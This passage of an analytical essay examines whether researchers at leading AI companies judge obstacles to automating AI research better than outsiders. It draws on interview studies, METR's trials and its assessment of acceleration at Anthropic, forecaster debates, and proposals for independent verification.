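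The headline date of 2050 sounds earlier than the forecast really is. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This combines the medians of two separate answers, so it is only approximate.)

The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a far earlier date for a related milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. This milestone is reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, all of the update's forecasters expected the milestone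 in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, the most optimistic of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The two forecasts concern different milestones, and an AI that does research better than people might still be unable to do some office jobs. But few people who expect the first milestone in 2027 would expect the second to take until the 2050s. The panel's date may not be tested for decades, but it should be clear by the end of 2027 whether any company would make that exchange.

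## Whether researchers at leading AI companies judge obstacles better

Forecasters disagree sharply about when AI will be able to do AI research. Those who expect it in 2027 often point out that staff at the leading companies do too. These staff see unreleased models first, and the date of an invention depends on the people who know most about it. But working close to a problem might teach people about its obstacles without making them better forecasters. In 1901, Wilbur Wright knew better than almost anyone what flight still needed, yet he misjudged the date by decades.

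### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking how AI might come to automate AI research and what could prevent it. About one in seven of the 182 people they invited agreed to talk. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

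Field and colleagues recruited seven of their 25 interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Eight came from workshops at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and through earlier interviewees, whom the team asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left such a company. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits.

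Seventeen people described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of the research. They disagreed about how serious the remaining obstacles were. Most of the company researchers thought incremental improvements would be enough. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Former company researchers were divided, while most people from non-profits and the rest of industry expected major obstacles.

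One exception was a professor who expected AI to search through the many choices that affect how well a model learns, and who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work this way.

The divide is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups are small and their members influence one another. Interviewees reported that their colleagues tended to think as they did. If the correlation between colleagues' opinions is 0.5, seven opinions carry as much information as

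7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75

independent ones. Some of the contacts came through a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may have led Field and colleagues to company staff who take rapid self-improvement unusually seriously. They also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the transcripts into categories for the comparison.

### Computing power, data and research taste

Sixteen interviewees named constraints that could limit automated AI research or change its course. Eleven mentioned computing power. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, so a system that thinks a hundred times faster may still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Some interviewees thought engineers could solve this by building more computing capacity, and others saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth.

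Five mentioned the quantity or quality of data. One company researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Another thought that a model must be able to judge its own answers before it can improve without help. This researcher argued that human time would stop being a major constraint once models could do so.

Fifteen interviewees, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many said that models lacked creativity or "research taste". Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already generate many ideas. A doctoral student said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their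 data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the exceptions.

Computing power is close to being a named obstacle, because researchers can measure how much of it an experiment needs. Research taste becomes a named obstacle only if somebody specifies a test for it. A researcher at a large technology company suggested measuring how well models evaluate research ideas in a field they had not been trained on.

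### What would have changed their minds

Field and colleagues also asked interviewees which observations would change their views or show that AI research was speeding up, and interviewees discuss this in 22 of the transcripts. The table lists the suggestions that can now be checked, at least roughly.

| Suggested observation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and programming contests | Already achieved when the interviews took place |
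| AI discovers a new algorithm | Happened: Claude found the central algorithm for 3SUM |
| A time horizon of 40 hours | Probably reached, but hard to measure |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Some staff report this, but nobody has measured it directly |
| Companies keep their most advanced models for internal use | Partly: they use stronger models before or without releasing them |
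| AI proposes a new training method and shows that it works on a large model | No sign of this by October 2026 |
| AI judges research ideas well | Still weak in METR's tests of November 2026 |
| AI becomes about equally good at everything | No |

The company researcher who proposed the 40-hour horizon thought it was about five doublings away. At one doubling every four months, it would arrive in the spring of 2027. If we start from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026, the horizon would reach 40 hours in September 2026 at the same rate. METR's test can't reliably measure a horizon that long.

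The observations that have happened mostly concern carrying out well-defined work, while those that have not mostly concern choosing what to work on. The 15 interviewees who separated the two included people from both sides, and they seem to have identified a real difference. The student who doubted that current models could have groundbreaking ideas also expected AI to find much more efficient ways to pre-train models within one or two years, or by autumn 2027 at the latest.

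### Knowledge, selection and incentives

Company researchers may be more confident because they know more. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and the objections people raised then, which turned out to be false. Seeing supposed barriers repeatedly overcome would give these researchers a reason to doubt new ones.

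However, researchers may remember obstacles that were overcome within a year more easily than those that remain, such as AI systems' inability to keep learning after training. To find out how often objections turn out to be wrong, someone would have to record all of them when they are first made.

The companies may also attract and reward people who already expected success. Interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading companies. Sceptical interviewees added that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics face pressure in the opposite direction. One professor said that in universities "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that academics who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being taken for crackpots, and a company researcher thought they might fear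 for their funding.

These explanations are compatible, since a person can join a company out of enthusiasm and then learn something there that justifies it. To separate the explanations, somebody could question researchers before they apply for a job, after they sign a contract, and again after a few months of seeing unreleased results. If selection explains the divide, they should be confident before applying. If pay explains it, they should become more confident once they sign, and if knowledge explains it, only after they see the results. The four former employees interviewed cannot settle this, because people who lose confidence may be more likely to leave.

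Forecast scores could also help show whether company researchers judge obstacles better. Company leaders have recently been slightly too optimistic, while most other groups have been too cautious. But when progress is fast, anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look well informed. A better comparison would include many questions about milestones that were not reached by the date specified.

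One could also show the private evidence to outsiders who have no stake in the company and see whether they change their minds. METR has done something similar at Anthropic.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR had already found that people can be wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Economists and machine learning experts were further off, predicting a reduction of nearly 40%.

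METR (2026) reported the following February that developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true improvement was probably larger, because many developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. The data may therefore be missing the tasks on which AI helped most.

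The trial is a good reason to distrust small reported gains. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the developers would have guessed 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size when they reported working 12 times as fast, the true figure would still be 8. But nobody knows whether the error stays that small, because people doing projects they would never have attempted without AI can only guess how long those projects would have taken without it.

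METR (2026) applied this lesson in its May review of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used a model. METR considered the results weak evidence because of the small sample, the wording of the questions, and its own earlier findings on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

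### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used AI services that Anthropic provided free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

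METR compared progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

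METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain why progress had accelerated. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

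That last finding is the most relevant to the question of obstacles, but outsiders cannot check it. Bot Mutiny lists what Anthropic removed from the published version: important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers know that METR looked for obstacles but not which ones it considered or why it dismissed them. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations very uncertain.

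The visit provides some evidence that company researchers know more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, which someone who looked only at released models could still argue.

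However, METR's staff have spent years measuring rapid progress in AI, so they are not typical outsiders. A sceptical professor might have read the same files differently. A better test would include several sceptical professors and record everyone's estimates before and after they saw the evidence.

Anthropic's public statements also suggest that company staff do not always exaggerate. In August 2026 the company stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two, judged this more likely to be too high than too low, and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

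The number two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there for acceleration plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. A company has reasons to describe rapid progress to investors, and may have reasons to report slower progress when a safety rule depends on the answer. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for acceleration. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

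### A company researcher who expects 2040

On 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed these questions on Patel's podcast. Erdil works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Erdil was the less confident of the two, which suggests that working at a leading company does not determine people's views. Patel reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

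Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about what happens if the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to use both so much more efficiently that each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil accepts that this could happen, but sees too little evidence that it would continue for many orders of magnitude before running out. Kokotajlo also said that current models need far more data than people do, but he expects this limitation to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. He thinks the main thing that could prevent loss of control is a decision to slow the companies down substantially.

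Field's interviewees also named computing power and data as constraints most often. Erdil and Kokotajlo could probably agree on a list of current obstacles and still be 13 years apart in their forecasts, because they disagree about how well AI will remove those obstacles.

Erdil now expects AGI sooner than he did in a 2025 interview with Patel, before Erdil joined Google DeepMind. The interview's opening discussion was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". The new job is not necessarily the reason for the change, since Patel, who does not work at a leading AI company, also moved to much earlier dates in that period.

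Other researchers who build models have named more specific obstacles. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, September 2026) brought together three from smaller and relatively open companies: John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. According to a Chinese account by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, all three thought it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in three or four years.

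Patel asked them what the most likely reason would be if no explosion had happened by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail in the real world. Schulman said that new models repeatedly impress people at first and then seem dull because they lack judgement. O'Neill worried that current methods might reach a limit and that AI built with them might be unable to invent the methods to replace them.

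O'Neill also described a failure that a specialist could measure. When developers repeatedly update a model for one company's work by training it on examples, the model starts to lose its general abilities after several hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. This helps explain why models still cannot learn on the job. People who train models every day can supply this sort of detail, which deserves more weight than the dates they predict for milestones.

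### When the best evidence is private

Outsiders can work out some consequences of what companies publish. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but was not on the team and did not see the unredacted assessment.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing as before. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast for the total to double:

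½ + ½ × 3 = 2.

Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times as much. That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

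The agreement is encouraging, but the calculation depends on the square root, which gives researchers' work and experiments equal weight. If researchers' work counts for 70% and experiments for 30%, the range of four to nine falls to roughly three to five. If the shares are reversed, it rises to between 10 and 39. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, tried to infer the same quantity from the growth in Anthropic's code output, but others at METR disagree with his result. One difficulty is that code that is easier to produce lets people test more ideas without necessarily finding more good ones.

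Companies could also let outsiders measure their staff's judgement without revealing secrets. Anthropic showed METR its forecasts for a future model. An evaluator could ask individual researchers for 90% ranges on dozens of the quantities in such forecasts, wait for the results, and publish only how many fell inside each person's ranges. This is Cooke's test for experts, and it would show whether company researchers are well calibrated about the next model. If academics answered the same questions with the same background data, the comparison would also show how much of the difference between the two groups comes from access to that data.

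Such arrangements currently depend on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and midway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. But it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement.

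A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. Several of Field's interviewees favoured mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated their research. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full assessment without publishing details that would help competitors.

Outsiders can run some tests themselves. One of Field's interviewees suggested checking whether an AI system could train a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely on its own. Universities and public institutes can afford to train models of that size, so they could repeat the test with each newly released system and publish every step where a person had to intervene.
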